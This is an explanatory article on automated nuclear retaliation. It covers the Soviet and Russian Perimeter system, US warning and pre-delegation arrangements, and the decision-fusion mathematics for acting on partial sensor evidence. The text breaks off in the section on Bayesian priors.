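# Automated nuclear retaliation on partial warning: when software must act on three or four of five signs of attack

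## What would retaliation software have to decide?

Automated nuclear retaliation gives software a part in deciding whether to retaliate against a nuclear attack. A program collects reports from satellites, radars and other sensors, compares them with what its designers expect an attack to look like, and orders a counterattack or enables one. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, during the Cold War, and some American writers have since urged the United States to build its own.

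Retaliation software may have to decide whether to strike on incomplete evidence. Suppose its designers expect an attack to produce five signs: satellites detect missile launches, radars track incoming objects, instruments at home register nuclear explosions, contact with the national leadership fails, and intelligence shows the adversary preparing for war. If only three or four signs are present, the cause could be a fault, or a real attack by an enemy that hid its preparations or knocked out a radar. The program must then strike or hold according to rules its designers set in advance.

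The five signs are an illustration. Real warning systems measure similar things, but the list does not come from any published design, and it is unclear who first posed the puzzle as "three or four of five". The nearest early statement is Thompson's article *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, written soon after NATO and the Warsaw Pact installed medium-range nuclear missiles in Europe. Thompson argued against letting computers launch missiles on warning, because a program can judge reliably only if its designers have described in advance every circumstance that might affect the judgement. The title refers to an alert in 1960, when a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack. Thompson does not count signs, but the problem is much the same, because the readings fit both an attack and something harmless.

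### Why the decision has to be quick

The threat of nuclear retaliation is meant to deter attack, but it works only if a devastating response would still come after an adversary has struck first. Winnefeld (2019) is a former commander of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attack. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, he describes an American system built to respond before an attack can destroy most of the nuclear forces, the network that controls them, and the president.

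The worry about losing the forces grew as missiles became more accurate. Borning (1987) reported in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* that the American Minuteman III was accurate to 280 metres, compared with 1,300 for the older Titan II, and that Soviet missiles had improved from 1,400 metres to 350. This put even heavily protected silos at risk, because a silo cannot move and the enemy knows where it is. Submarines at sea and aircraft did not have this problem, so the Soviet Union, which kept a larger proportion of its weapons on land than the United States did, had more to fear.

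The leadership is a smaller and perhaps more tempting target. Winnefeld writes that even a small nuclear strike could threaten the American command system, and that if the president died before acting, getting a usable order from a successor would be very difficult.

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. According to Borning, satellites detect the burning engine seconds after launch, and processed data are ready within minutes. The early-warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain detect the missile within 15 minutes, about halfway through its flight. Missiles from submarines near the coast take less time, and so did the missiles stationed in Europe in the 1980s. Borning estimates that the Soviet Union had 12 minutes or less against the American Pershing II, and Thompson puts the flight time in Europe at eight minutes.

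Some of that time goes on the launch itself. According to a 1975 RAND report published by the National Security Archive (2019), Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. That leaves eight of the radar's fifteen minutes for officers to assess the warning, find the president, verify his identity, and explain the options and their consequences. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, assured a senator in 1961 that fifteen minutes would be enough to assess the warning, hold an emergency conference, give the order, and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. But analysts in a White House planning study from the same period doubted that the radars could give high-confidence warning, and thought it essential not to fire missiles, which cannot be recalled, on a false warning.

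The main argument for automating part of the job is that the time between detection and impact is shrinking. On that basis, Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand* argues for an automated response system that uses artificial intelligence.

### What the signs measure

An attack would not produce the five signs at once. In the order in which they would normally appear:

- Intelligence that the adversary is preparing for war comes before any launch. Planners call it strategic warning, and it consists of things like the dispersal of nuclear forces and a rise in their readiness. The National Security Archive cautions that analysts may fail to detect such preparations, or may misread them.
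- Launches seen by satellite are, physically, heat. Infrared sensors register the exhaust of a missile engine, and computers have to turn the raw readings into a report of missiles.
- Incoming objects tracked by radar are reflections from things in flight. Radar works on a different physical principle from infrared, so it can serve as a check on the satellites.
- Nuclear explosions at home are the first sign that damage has begun. The United States deployed a Bomb Alarm System for this purpose around 1960. Perimeter, as described by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors.
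- Loss of contact with the leadership is a fact about a communications link. Perimeter's designers took a dead link, after an explosion, to mean dead leaders. A broken cable or a failed transmitter would give the same reading.

Calling a sign present or absent is already a simplification. bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, a short analysis from a Bavarian research institute, points out that sensor programs work with vague quantities, such as brightness and size, that can fall anywhere between "applies" and "does not apply". Somebody has to choose how bright a flash must be before it counts as a launch. The program's count of three or four signs therefore depends on a cut-off chosen earlier for each sensor, and any of these cut-offs could be wrong.

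### Four outcomes and two errors

Winnefeld sorts nuclear alerts by whether the attack is real and whether the president orders an immediate response. The same classification applies if a program makes the decision instead of the president.

| | Launch | No launch |
|---|---|---|
| Attack under way | Retaliation | Missed attack |
| No attack | War by mistake, after a false alarm | Close call |

A missed attack is a real attack that the system does not recognise in time to respond. A false alarm is a report of an attack that is not happening. Winnefeld considers an unanswered attack and a launch on false warning to be disasters that should be preventable. He thinks both are more likely than people who have never rehearsed the procedure believe.

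The world can survive many false alarms as long as something can stop a warning from leading to a launch. For most of the nuclear age, that safeguard has been a person who could doubt the warning. If software launches by itself, any false alarm that satisfies its rule starts a war.

Designers also cannot fully guard against both errors at once. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) describes an "always-never" tension, in which weapons should always work on a valid order and never go off without one. Forces that can fire immediately or automatically are more prone to accidental use, but heavy safeguards make it more likely that an enemy will destroy or disable the forces before they fire.

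How bad a missed attack would be depends on what survives it. *Launch Under Attack*, an article in the American online defence magazine War on the Rocks, argues that having the option to launch early does not make the United States more likely to answer a real attack, because it would answer anyway. On this argument, the option makes a launch more likely only when the warning is false. This seems right for a country with missile submarines at sea, at least about whether it would retaliate at all; how much damage its surviving weapons could do is a separate question. The argument is weaker for a country with most of its weapons in silos, and weaker still for one that expects the first strike to kill everyone who could order retaliation.

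A launch also cannot be undone, whereas holding fire leaves the option of launching later, as long as weapons remain and some person or device can order their use.

### Three moments to launch

Borning distinguishes three policies by how long a state waits before retaliating. Under launch on warning, the state fires when sensors indicate that missiles are on the way, before any has exploded. Under launch on impact, it fires only after a report of at least one nuclear explosion. Under a policy of riding out the attack, it absorbs the strike and retaliates only after positive verification that the attack took place.

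Writers use "launch under attack" in different senses. Borning found that some treat it as a synonym for launch on warning, while others reserve it for cases with stronger confirmation, which might mean an actual explosion or agreement between redundant sensors. According to the National Security Archive, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the two terms the same definition during the Cold War. But Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and leading critic of the policy, held that the term had a narrower meaning for commanders given advance authority to use nuclear weapons, requiring them to wait for confirmation of an attack.

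The choice of policy limits how many signs the software can count. Before the first explosion, an attack will normally have produced at most three of the five signs (intelligence, satellite reports and radar tracks), or two if the attacker concealed its preparations. A program that requires four signs is therefore a launch-on-impact system in practice, unless the link to the leadership fails before the first explosion. A program that requires three can launch on warning, but only if all three of these early signs have appeared.

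Launch on warning has had powerful opponents. A witness recalled McNamara telling a general that the United States would never do it while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant buying 10,000 Minuteman missiles so that enough would survive. The option still entered American war plans in the late 1970s. George W. Bush and Barack Obama criticised the posture as candidates, but neither changed it as president. The National Security Archive reads Vladimir Putin's remarks of October 2018 as a strong indication that Russia has a similar posture. China appears to be moving the same way. According to the US Defense Department's assessment of December 2025, cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, China has radars and infrared satellites that would let it strike back before the first enemy warhead explodes.

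### Three degrees of automation

Software can take part in any of these policies without launching anything. At the lowest level of automation, it only warns people, by processing sensor data and showing them the result. People then decide, and they too may have to act on partial evidence. According to an article in War on the Rocks, "medium or high confidence" of a threat is enough under the American procedure to convene the president and advisers, and the president may order a launch before anyone has confirmed that the warning is genuine.

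At a middle degree of automation, the software either recommends a course of action or transfers the authority to launch. A recommendation formally leaves the decision with a person, but it is doubtful that the person really decides when only minutes are available. According to the bidt analysis, the staff could then only believe the machine's output. Schwartz and Horowitz describe Perimeter, which transferred authority, as semi-autonomous. Once it had registered an explosion and found the link to the leadership dead, it passed the power to launch to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker, who still had to decide whether to use it.

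At the highest degree of automation, which Schwartz and Horowitz describe following a US Defense Department definition, the software could fire nuclear weapons without further human intervention once switched on. People would still make choices, but they would make them before an attack. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, describes a scheme in which the president works through a comprehensive set of scenarios in conference and settles the response to each one.

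Real proposals do not always fit a single level. Borning discusses a plan that the physicist Richard Garwin suggested for use if American submarines ever became vulnerable. The United States would launch about 50 missiles on a satellite warning. The response would be entirely predetermined, and the national leadership would only judge whether a massive attack was really under way. Garwin's plan thus automated the choice of response but left people to assess the evidence, the task that a counting program would take over. It also required only one kind of sensor, which corresponds to one sign out of five in the illustration.

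The last design choice is what the software should do when the people in command are gone. Engineers usually want a machine to stop when it loses its operator, and call that fail-safe. A fail-deadly system instead retaliates by default when its commanders are lost. Such a system need not involve a computer. British prime ministers write "letters of last resort" that tell submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed, and such a letter can authorise a strike. In a fail-deadly program, the fifth sign, lost contact with the commanders, is evidence of an attack and also means that nobody at the top is left to report a false alarm.

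## Has anyone built such a system?

The Soviet Union built most of one, called Perimeter. It went on duty in January 1985, and Russia still operates it. By most accounts it can detect an attack automatically. It is less clear whether it can also launch without a human decision, because people who worked on Soviet missile control contradict each other.

### How Perimeter came about

Soviet officers in the 1970s feared an American first strike. General Varfolomei Korobushin was responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. In Hines's *Interview with Colonel General Korobushin* (1992), he recalled firmly believing that the United States was willing and able to attack first. The Soviets relied mainly on responding quickly. Once radars had confirmed an attack, about 14 minutes before impact, an order from Moscow could reach every launch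 site in 13 seconds. Korobushin thought this was fast enough even if the leaders took more than ten minutes to decide. The plan still depended on the leaders being alive to give the order.

*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a collection of interviews made for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, includes testimony from General Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chiefs of the General Staff on doctrine. He said the military first worked on preventing unauthorized launches, and then on how to guarantee a launch. It duplicated the channels for orders, by telephone and by radio, and finally added rockets that could broadcast an order from the air. According to *Что такое система «Мертвая рука» («Периметр») и как она работает*, an explainer from the Russian news outlet RBC, a secret decree of 1974 gave the rocket project to the Yuzhnoye design bureau in Dnepropetrovsk, partly out of fear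 that enemy jamming would cut the ordinary channels.

The Soviet Union fully rehearsed the use of the rockets on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, reconstructed the exercise from interviews. In his account, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), the General Staff activated a radio station near Moscow from a simulated war room in Leningrad. The station sent a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order, and one of the missiles launched toward a target area in Kamchatka. RBC says the rocket took off from near Polotsk, in Belarus, but agrees about the relay. The exercise showed that an order could travel this way, but it can hardly have shown whether the sensors would recognise an attack,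 since there was no nuclear explosion for them to detect.

### The reported logic, step by step

The fullest public account comes from Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Strategic Rocket Forces who worked on the system. The journalist Nicholas Thompson (not the Thompson who wrote about the Greenland radar) interviewed him for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). The sequence below combines Yarynich's account with details from other sources.

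1. A high official switches the system on in a crisis. Until then it lies semi-dormant. Blair describes the switch as a "fail deadly" message from the General Staff, containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. The system monitors its sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If there seems to have been one, the system checks whether any communication links to the General Staff's war room still work.
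4. If a link works, a waiting period runs, probably of between 15 minutes and an hour. If no further signs of attack arrive, the system treats the officials who could order a counterattack as alive, and shuts down.
5. If the links are dead, launch authority passes immediately to whoever is on duty in the bunker, bypassing the normal layers of command.
6. The crew can then launch the command rockets, which carry radio transmitters in place of nuclear warheads.

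Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, writes in *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* that the rockets transmit the launch order and authorisation codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. Missiles in silos can respond without any action by their crews. Korobushin said that the rockets' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with a little over 100 for ordinary missile silos.

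### A chain, not a count

Every condition in Perimeter's chain must hold before the crew receives its authority. A program that required any three of the five signs, by contrast, could act on satellite, radar and intelligence warnings even if there had been no explosions. Perimeter directly checks for only two of the five signs, explosions at home and lost contact with the leadership, and it requires both. Satellite, radar and intelligence reports matter only because they might persuade an official to turn the system on.

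One working line to the General Staff should therefore block the transfer, however many explosions the sensors register. Dead lines without explosions should not cause a transfer either. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set the system off, Korobushin answered that "the system is not on" outside a crisis.

The strictness increases the risk of missing an attack. If a surprise strike killed the leaders before anyone had activated Perimeter, the system would still be dormant. In his chapter, Podvig supposes that the supreme commander would give his authorisation fairly early in a conflict, which is possible only if the conflict begins before the strike that kills the leaders.

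The switch is also a looser condition than it sounds, because somebody has to judge what counts as a crisis. Vitalii Kataev, a Central Committee defence official who joined in Korobushin's interview, said that his department had considered the early 1980s "a pre-wartime period" and kept staff on duty at night. He did not say that anyone switched Perimeter on then, but by his department's standard, the first condition could have held for years.

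#### Where the chain still has to judge partial evidence

The chain moves the problem of partial evidence into its individual steps, especially the sensor step. Korobushin described the trigger as a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure. But in the study that accompanied the interviews, as quoted by Burr and Savranskaya (2009) in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, the sensors react to light, "or seismic shock, or radiation, or atmospheric density". If the designers required every signal, an explosion that one kind of sensor missed would not count, but if they required only one, an earthquake alone could satisfy the step. The difference in wording is weak evidence of how the system worked, since Korobushin's words survive only as notes in translation.

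Danilevich also said that the seismic activity had to indicate a "massive hit", which implies that one or two explosions would not be enough. No public account gives the threshold or the number of stations that have to report.

The communications step has similar gaps. Thompson says how long the system waits if the line is alive, but not how long a line must stay silent before the system treats it as dead. The accounts also disagree about which line the system checks. Thompson and Blair say it checks its links to the General Staff, while in Podvig's chapter the equipment must confirm that it has lost contact with the supreme commander. A president could lose his connection while the General Staff still had its own, so the two versions could give different results in the same attack.

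Planners also considered a version that would have launched by default. As Podvig describes it, once the system had been activated, the command rockets would launch automatically unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. In Yarynich's account, by contrast, a quiet period on a working line leads to a shutdown. Under the rejected plan, a fault that blocked the stop order could have been enough to start a war. Podvig writes that the system was not deployed this way partly because it might have been impossible to stop the process.

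Another part of the Soviet system used something closer to a count, but for passing on warnings. According to Podvig's chapter, which is hedged throughout on this point, command posts normally confirmed a satellite warning before passing it on. If the number of indications exceeded a certain minimum, the warning might go to the highest levels automatically. The supreme commander could not issue a launch order without a "missile attack" signal, for which radars normally had to confirm what the satellites had detected. Because the satellites did not cover every launch area, radar alone could be enough, but the criteria might then be stricter and the tracking time longer. The designers apparently compensated for a missing sign by requiring stronger evidence from the remaining one. All this automation produced a report to people, who still had to decide whether to believe it.

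### Was there always a person at the end?

Viktor Surikov, a former deputy director of a Soviet missile research institute, spoke about the automatic trigger in Hines's *Interview with Viktor M Surikov* (1993). The journalist David Hoffman described the bunker crew in interviews around the time of his book *The Dead Hand* (2009). The table ranks the accounts roughly by how close each source was to the system.

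| Account | Closeness to the system | Who or what makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Surikov | Said that he and his subordinates designed the sensor trigger | The automatic trigger was never realised |
| Korobushin | Responsible for the rocket forces' control systems | The system itself; nobody needs to push a button |
| Yarynich, through Thompson | Rocket forces colonel who worked on it, reported by a journalist | The crew on duty in the bunker |
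| Danilevich, in Hines and colleagues | Senior General Staff officer, not a designer | The military rejected the automatic version |
| Blair | Outside analyst who interviewed designers and operators | Almost entirely the system; a small team does mechanical tasks |
| Hoffman | Journalist | Three duty officers |
| Podvig's chapter | Outside researcher using published sources | A person at a central or reserve command centre |

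The two closest witnesses contradict each other. Korobushin said in December 1992 that a system already in place would launch all the remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre had been destroyed. Nine months later, Surikov said that the chief of the General Staff, Marshal Akhromeyev, had rejected the automatic trigger on Korobushin's own recommendation.

Surikov seems the better witness, because he had little reason to invent a story in which his own design was rejected. Korobushin had some reason to make the system sound complete, since he was telling an American that American plans to strike the Soviet leadership would have been futile. This is a guess about motives, though, and Korobushin may have known something Surikov did not.

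Danilevich's interview has the advantage of being on tape, and he sided with Surikov. He said that an automatic system could cause an accidental nuclear war and that the idea had been rejected. But earlier in the same conversation he described a rocket that would launch after a massive hit and signal the remaining weapons to fire, without mentioning a crew. When Hines pointed out that in the American system somebody had to push a button, Danilevich answered "Yes, that's right", but it is hard to tell which country's system he meant.

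A document from the time is more useful than any of these memories. Podvig's *Dr Strangelove meets reality* (2006) includes an extract from an internal Central Committee paper of 1985 by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the department for military industry. Belyakov complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the top leadership would activate in a crisis, had not received adequate attention. Perimeter was already on duty by then, and he would hardly have asked for something the country had. His complaint also fits Surikov's story that the party secretary responsible for military industry approved the automatic trigger and the General Staff rejected it. The document doesn't show whether anyone built such a system after 1985.

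Blair's account is closer to Yarynich's than it first appears, because both put a few people at the end of the chain. In Blair's account these people only carried out "certain mechanical procedures", while in Yarynich's they received the authority to launch. Podvig thought Blair had confused two separate things. Missiles might fire from their silos without local crews once an order reached them, but that had little to do with whether a machine could issue the order. When Blair published his theory, other specialists consulted by the *New York Times* found it unlikely but not impossible, according to The Independent. By 2007 Blair was calling the retaliation "semi-automatic".

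According to a 2009 Daily Kos post, which matches Hoffman's account, the officers had a checklist and could launch if the switch was on, all communication with the Kremlin or the commanders had stopped, and there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. The system had just checked these same conditions. A crew that only repeated the check would catch some technical errors, but it would be a real safeguard only if its members felt free to refuse. None of the accounts describes their orders on that point.

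The accounts are also not all independent. Podvig's chapter draws on both Blair and Yarynich, and he admits that there is almost no information about Russian command and control. Retellings add errors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson's article, put "a single man" in the bunker, but Hoffman describes three.

On balance, the evidence suggests a system that automated everything except the final decision. The 1985 complaint and Surikov's testimony are the strongest evidence, and both support this conclusion. Korobushin's contrary statement limits confidence in it to moderate, but is probably not enough reason to abandon it.

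### The American arrangements

Danilevich said twice that the Americans had such a system too, and had it earlier. He was partly right. The United States built or authorised counterparts to most of Perimeter's steps, but no public account describes it joining them into a single automatic sequence.

The United States had the Bomb Alarm System to detect nuclear explosions. Western Union designed it in 1959, and it was in full operation from 1962 to 1967. Optical sensors near American cities and military bases, and at the early-warning radars in Greenland and Britain, were built to detect the flash of a nuclear explosion. Each sensor was meant to send its report by telephone or telegraph line before the blast destroyed it. The designers had to distinguish a nuclear flash from lightning, sunlight and electrical surges, which was much the same problem as with Perimeter's sensors. The Bomb Alarm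 System only informed people and had no connection to a launch order.

The American counterpart to the Soviet command rockets was the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which used a Minuteman missile carrying a radio transmitter to reach strategic forces during a nuclear attack. Hines told Danilevich that a person had to launch the rocket, which then sent its signals to automatic equipment. If the evidence from Surikov and Podvig is right, the deployed Soviet system worked much the same way at this stage.

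The United States relied on pre-delegation in case it lost its leadership, giving lower commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. According to Blair, American commanders could order retaliation if they had lost communication with the national authorities and there were signs of nuclear detonations on American soil, which are also Perimeter's two main conditions. Blair dated such arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s and presumed in 1993 that they were still in effect. He also wrote that the military in both countries held all the codes needed for a full attack, contrary to the common belief that only the presidents did.

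Pre-delegation and Perimeter differ mainly in who checks the conditions. Under pre-delegation, a commander receives the authority to act before the crisis, and must then decide whether the signs amount to an attack and whether silence means that the leaders are gone. In Perimeter, equipment checks both conditions, and the crew receives authority only if they are met. This kept control more centralised in peacetime, which suited the Soviet system, but it left the most difficult assessment to sensors and fixed thresholds. A commander might know things that no sensor measures, such as whether a major exercise is under way. But pre-delegation gives more people the ability to start a nuclear war, and any of them could misjudge the situation.

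### Perimeter in 2025 and 2026

Claims about Perimeter's present state come from sources of very different authority, and press reports tend to mix them together.

In the clearest official statement, from 2011, General Sergei Karakayev, commander of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*, in Adevărul, quotes him as saying that when an order could not reach some launchers in the usual way, Perimeter's rockets could deliver it. This describes a backup channel for an order and does not imply that the system would make the decision.

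The best-known recent mention of the "Dead Hand" is a political threat that Dmitry Medvedev, the former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, made in a public exchange with Donald Trump in the summer of 2025. On 1 August, Trump responded by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions. Medvedev's remark shows that Russian politicians find the system useful for frightening opponents, but it doesn't reveal how the system works.

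In September 2026, the *Sunday Times*, the Danish organisation Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, published more detailed evidence in a joint investigation based on about 2.5 million Russian procurement files and other public records, along with satellite images. According to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026), they found a large expansion of an underground command centre, Object 1335, inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals. The work used about 20,000 tonnes of steel, and the documents mention at least 24 underground chambers. Purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021.

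Procurement records can show that somebody built a bunker but not what its computers do, so the investigators also relied on publications by Russian officers. A retired major general, V. G. Khalin, wrote in 2022 that work was under way to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty at the site. Colonel Y. Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023. These officers are probably better informed than any foreign journalist, but their publications are not statements by the Russian government.

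*Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"* (Yesina, 2026), an article in the Russian government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, reported that the army had modernised Perimeter. It attributes this conclusion to the British and Danish journalists and supports it with comments from an American and a Norwegian academic, so it repeats the foreign report and is not official confirmation.

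The investigators described what they found as a revival of the system. Podvig objected, telling The Insider that "nothing was ever deactivated". He accepts that Russia built the facility and that it belongs to the nuclear command system. In *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026), he adds that people use the names Dead Hand and Perimeter for that system "not quite correctly".

Khalin wrote in 2026 that the facility had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike". He could mean that missiles would fire without local crews once someone had given the order, which Podvig has long accepted. He could also mean that the facility can give the order itself, which would be the trigger that Akhromeyev reportedly refused in the 1980s. Even if he meant the second, it would remain unclear whether Russia ever intends to switch that mode on.

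## How can a program turn five signs into one decision?

By most accounts, Perimeter required every condition in a short chain to hold. A program that evaluated all five signs would need a more general rule. Each sign can be present or absent, which gives 32 combinations, and the designers would have to decide in advance which ones justify a launch.

Engineers call this problem decision fusion. It arises wherever a central computer receives yes-or-no reports from several imperfect sensors, as in environmental monitoring or factory fault detection. Missile defence also drove some of the early work. The American Strategic Defense Initiative funded *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987), which contains most of the mathematics a retaliation program would need.

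The simplest design counts the signs. A more careful design weights each sign, and a fuller one also factors in how likely an attack was beforehand and how bad each kind of mistake would be. All three start from two numbers for each sign. The detection probability is the chance that the sign appears in a real attack. The false-alarm probability is the chance that it appears when something other than an attack, such as a foreign rocket test or an electrical fault, makes the program check its sensors.

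### Counting the signs

Under a counting rule, the program acts when at least *k* out of *n* signs are present. Engineers call it the AND rule when it requires every sign and the OR rule when one sign is enough. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) treats both as special cases of the *k*-out-of-*n* rule.

If all the signs are equally reliable and err independently of each other, the binomial formula gives the rule's performance:

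P(at least *k* of *n* signs) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* signs out of *n*. The result is the chance that the rule detects an attack if *p* is the detection probability, or the chance of a mistaken launch if *p* is the false-alarm probability.

Suppose each of the five signs appears with probability 0.9 in an attack and 0.01 on an occasion without one, and that there are 1,000 occasions a year. These figures make the arithmetic easy and do not describe any real sensor.

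| Rule | Attacks caught | False launches per occasion | Average time between false launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 59% | 1 in 10 billion | 10 million years |
| Four of five | 92% | 5 in 100 million | 20,000 years |
| Three of five | 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 years |
| Two of five | 99.95% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 year |

Five-of-five often misses real attacks because each sign has a one in ten chance of not appearing, and one missing sign is enough to stop the launch. Four-of-five catches most of the attacks that five-of-five misses, and the invented system would still launch by mistake only about once in 20,000 years. Three-of-five catches another 7% of attacks but makes false launches about 200 times as frequent. On these figures, four-of-five looks like the obvious choice, but it will look less obvious once the assumptions behind the table change.

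The last column depends on the number of occasions, which is a guess. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler report in the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013) that American officers held between 43 and 255 "missile display conferences" a year from 1977 to 1983, the lowest level of conference for evaluating a possible launch. At 255 occasions a year, a three-of-five rule would err about once in 400 years. But a program would probably check its sensors more often than officers hold conferences, so the real number of occasions could also be well above 1,000.

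Adding sensors can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms. Thomopoulos and colleagues give the example of four sensors, each of which detects 95% of real events and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. A rule that requires any two of the four detects 99.95% of real events and gives a false alarm 1.4% of the time. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, treated the trade-off between the two errors as unavoidable, which is true only if the sensors stay the same.

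They also proved that this takes at least three sensors if the sensors are equally good and independent. With two, no rule can detect more than a single sensor without also giving more false alarms.

### Dual phenomenology: two out of two

The best-known counting rule in real use is dual phenomenology, under which the United States requires two physically different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. These are normally infrared satellites and radars, which makes it a two-of-two rule.

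With the invented figures, a two-of-two rule would catch 81% of attacks, compared with 90% for a single sign, but it would cut false alarms from 1 in 100 occasions to 1 in 10,000. A two-of-three rule would catch 97% of attacks, with about three false alarms in 10,000 occasions, but it would need a third kind of sensor that was as good as the other two and could report in time.

Marsh explains why the sensors have to detect different physical effects. A natural source of heat might look like a missile engine to an infrared satellite, but it would not produce a matching object on radar. Two infrared satellites could both give the same false alarm, so their agreement would be much weaker evidence of an attack. Borning thought the chance of simultaneous false alarms from satellites and radar was very small, though only "under normal circumstances".

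Waiting for the second sensor also takes time, which matters most when the missile comes from a submarine. In Marsh's timetable, radars detect such a missile 2 to 5 minutes after launch, and it lands after about 9 to 12. In the worst case, more than half the warning time would pass before the rule could be satisfied.

Sources differ on which two sensors count. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* gives infrared and nuclear-detonation sensors as its example. That pair can confirm that a missile carried a nuclear warhead, which radar cannot, but only when the warhead explodes, so a program that required both could not launch on warning. A 2011 internal instruction from US Strategic Command uses infrared and radar. According to Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, the instruction measures warning coverage by the ability to detect missiles with both. Each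 system counts as "green" if it covers at least 75% of the area from which a threat might come. A system rated green could therefore leave up to a quarter of that area uncovered, and a rule requiring both sensors would fail there even in a real attack.

It is also unclear how binding the requirement is. The Jamestown Foundation says it must be met before the United States retaliates. But the president may act on an unconfirmed warning, so dual phenomenology seems to bind the president less than the officers who assess the warning. Those officers may apply a stricter test. Barrett and colleagues write that in calm periods NORAD reports high confidence only if more than one radar system confirms what the satellites have detected. A program that launched by itself would have to apply one of these versions as a fixed rule, with no president able to disregard it.

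### Weighing the signs

A rule that only counts signs gives a dead telephone line the same weight as a nuclear explosion. The usual remedy is to weight each sign by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the reading during an attack divided by its probability without one.

If a sign is present, its likelihood ratio is the detection probability divided by the false-alarm probability. In the invented example that is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, so a sign is 90 times as likely to be present in an attack as without one. An absent sign has a ratio of (1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.01), or about 0.1, so it is evidence against an attack. If the signs are independent, the program can multiply the five ratios to get one figure for all the evidence.

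It is often easier to add logarithms than to multiply. Chair and Varshney derived the best rule of this kind in 1986, and Thomopoulos and colleagues built on it. The program computes

score = Σ log(*P*d / *P*f) for the signs present + Σ log((1 − *P*d) / (1 − *P*f)) for the signs absent

where *P*d and *P*f are each sign's detection and false-alarm probabilities, and launches if the score is above a threshold. With base-10 logarithms, each present sign in the example adds about 1.95 and each absent one subtracts about 1. Three present signs and two absent ones give a score of about 3.9, meaning that this pattern is roughly 7,400 times as likely in an attack as without one.

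When all the signs are equally reliable, each additional sign that is present raises the score by the same amount. Thomopoulos and colleagues showed that a threshold on the score is then equivalent to a threshold on the count. So counting is the best possible rule for yes-or-no signs that are independent and equally reliable. When some signs are more reliable than others, Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) describe equal voting as a choice made for simplicity in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*.

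Suppose that, when there is no attack, contact with the leadership fails one time in ten instead of one in a hundred, and the rest of the example stays the same. Lost contact plus any two other signs then gives a likelihood ratio of about 740, while three signs that do not include lost contact give about 8,200. A three-of-five rule would treat the two cases identically, although the evidence in the second is eleven times as strong.

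Weighting the sensors' decisions does not recover the information lost when each measurement is reduced to yes or no. Thomopoulos and colleagues calculated this loss for their four sensors. A central computer with the raw measurements could detect 99.98% of events with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 99.95% and 1.4% when it received only yes-or-no decisions. They suggested a compromise in which each sensor also reports a confidence level. This would suit a retaliation program better than a bare count, but the designers would also have to estimate how often each confidence level is wrong, and those estimates could contain errors.

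The designers still have to choose the threshold, because the formula does not set it. Thomopoulos and colleagues assumed that nobody knows how likely the event is, and used the Neyman-Pearson test. The designers fix the false-alarm rate they will tolerate, then choose the rule that detects the most real events without exceeding it. If they tolerated one false launch in 10,000 years in the invented example, they would choose four-of-five, because three-of-five would cause false launches more often than that and five-of-five would miss more attacks. The test does not require them to guess how likely a nuclear attack is. But it is hard to see how they could defend the rate they chose to tolerate without some view of how likely an attack is and how much harm each mistake would do.

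### Adding the prior and the costs

The same three signs should be more convincing during a war scare than on a quiet Sunday. Bayesian updating makes this explicit. It starts from the prior probability, written as odds for or against an attack, and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio:

odds of an attack after the signs = odds before the signs × likelihood ratio

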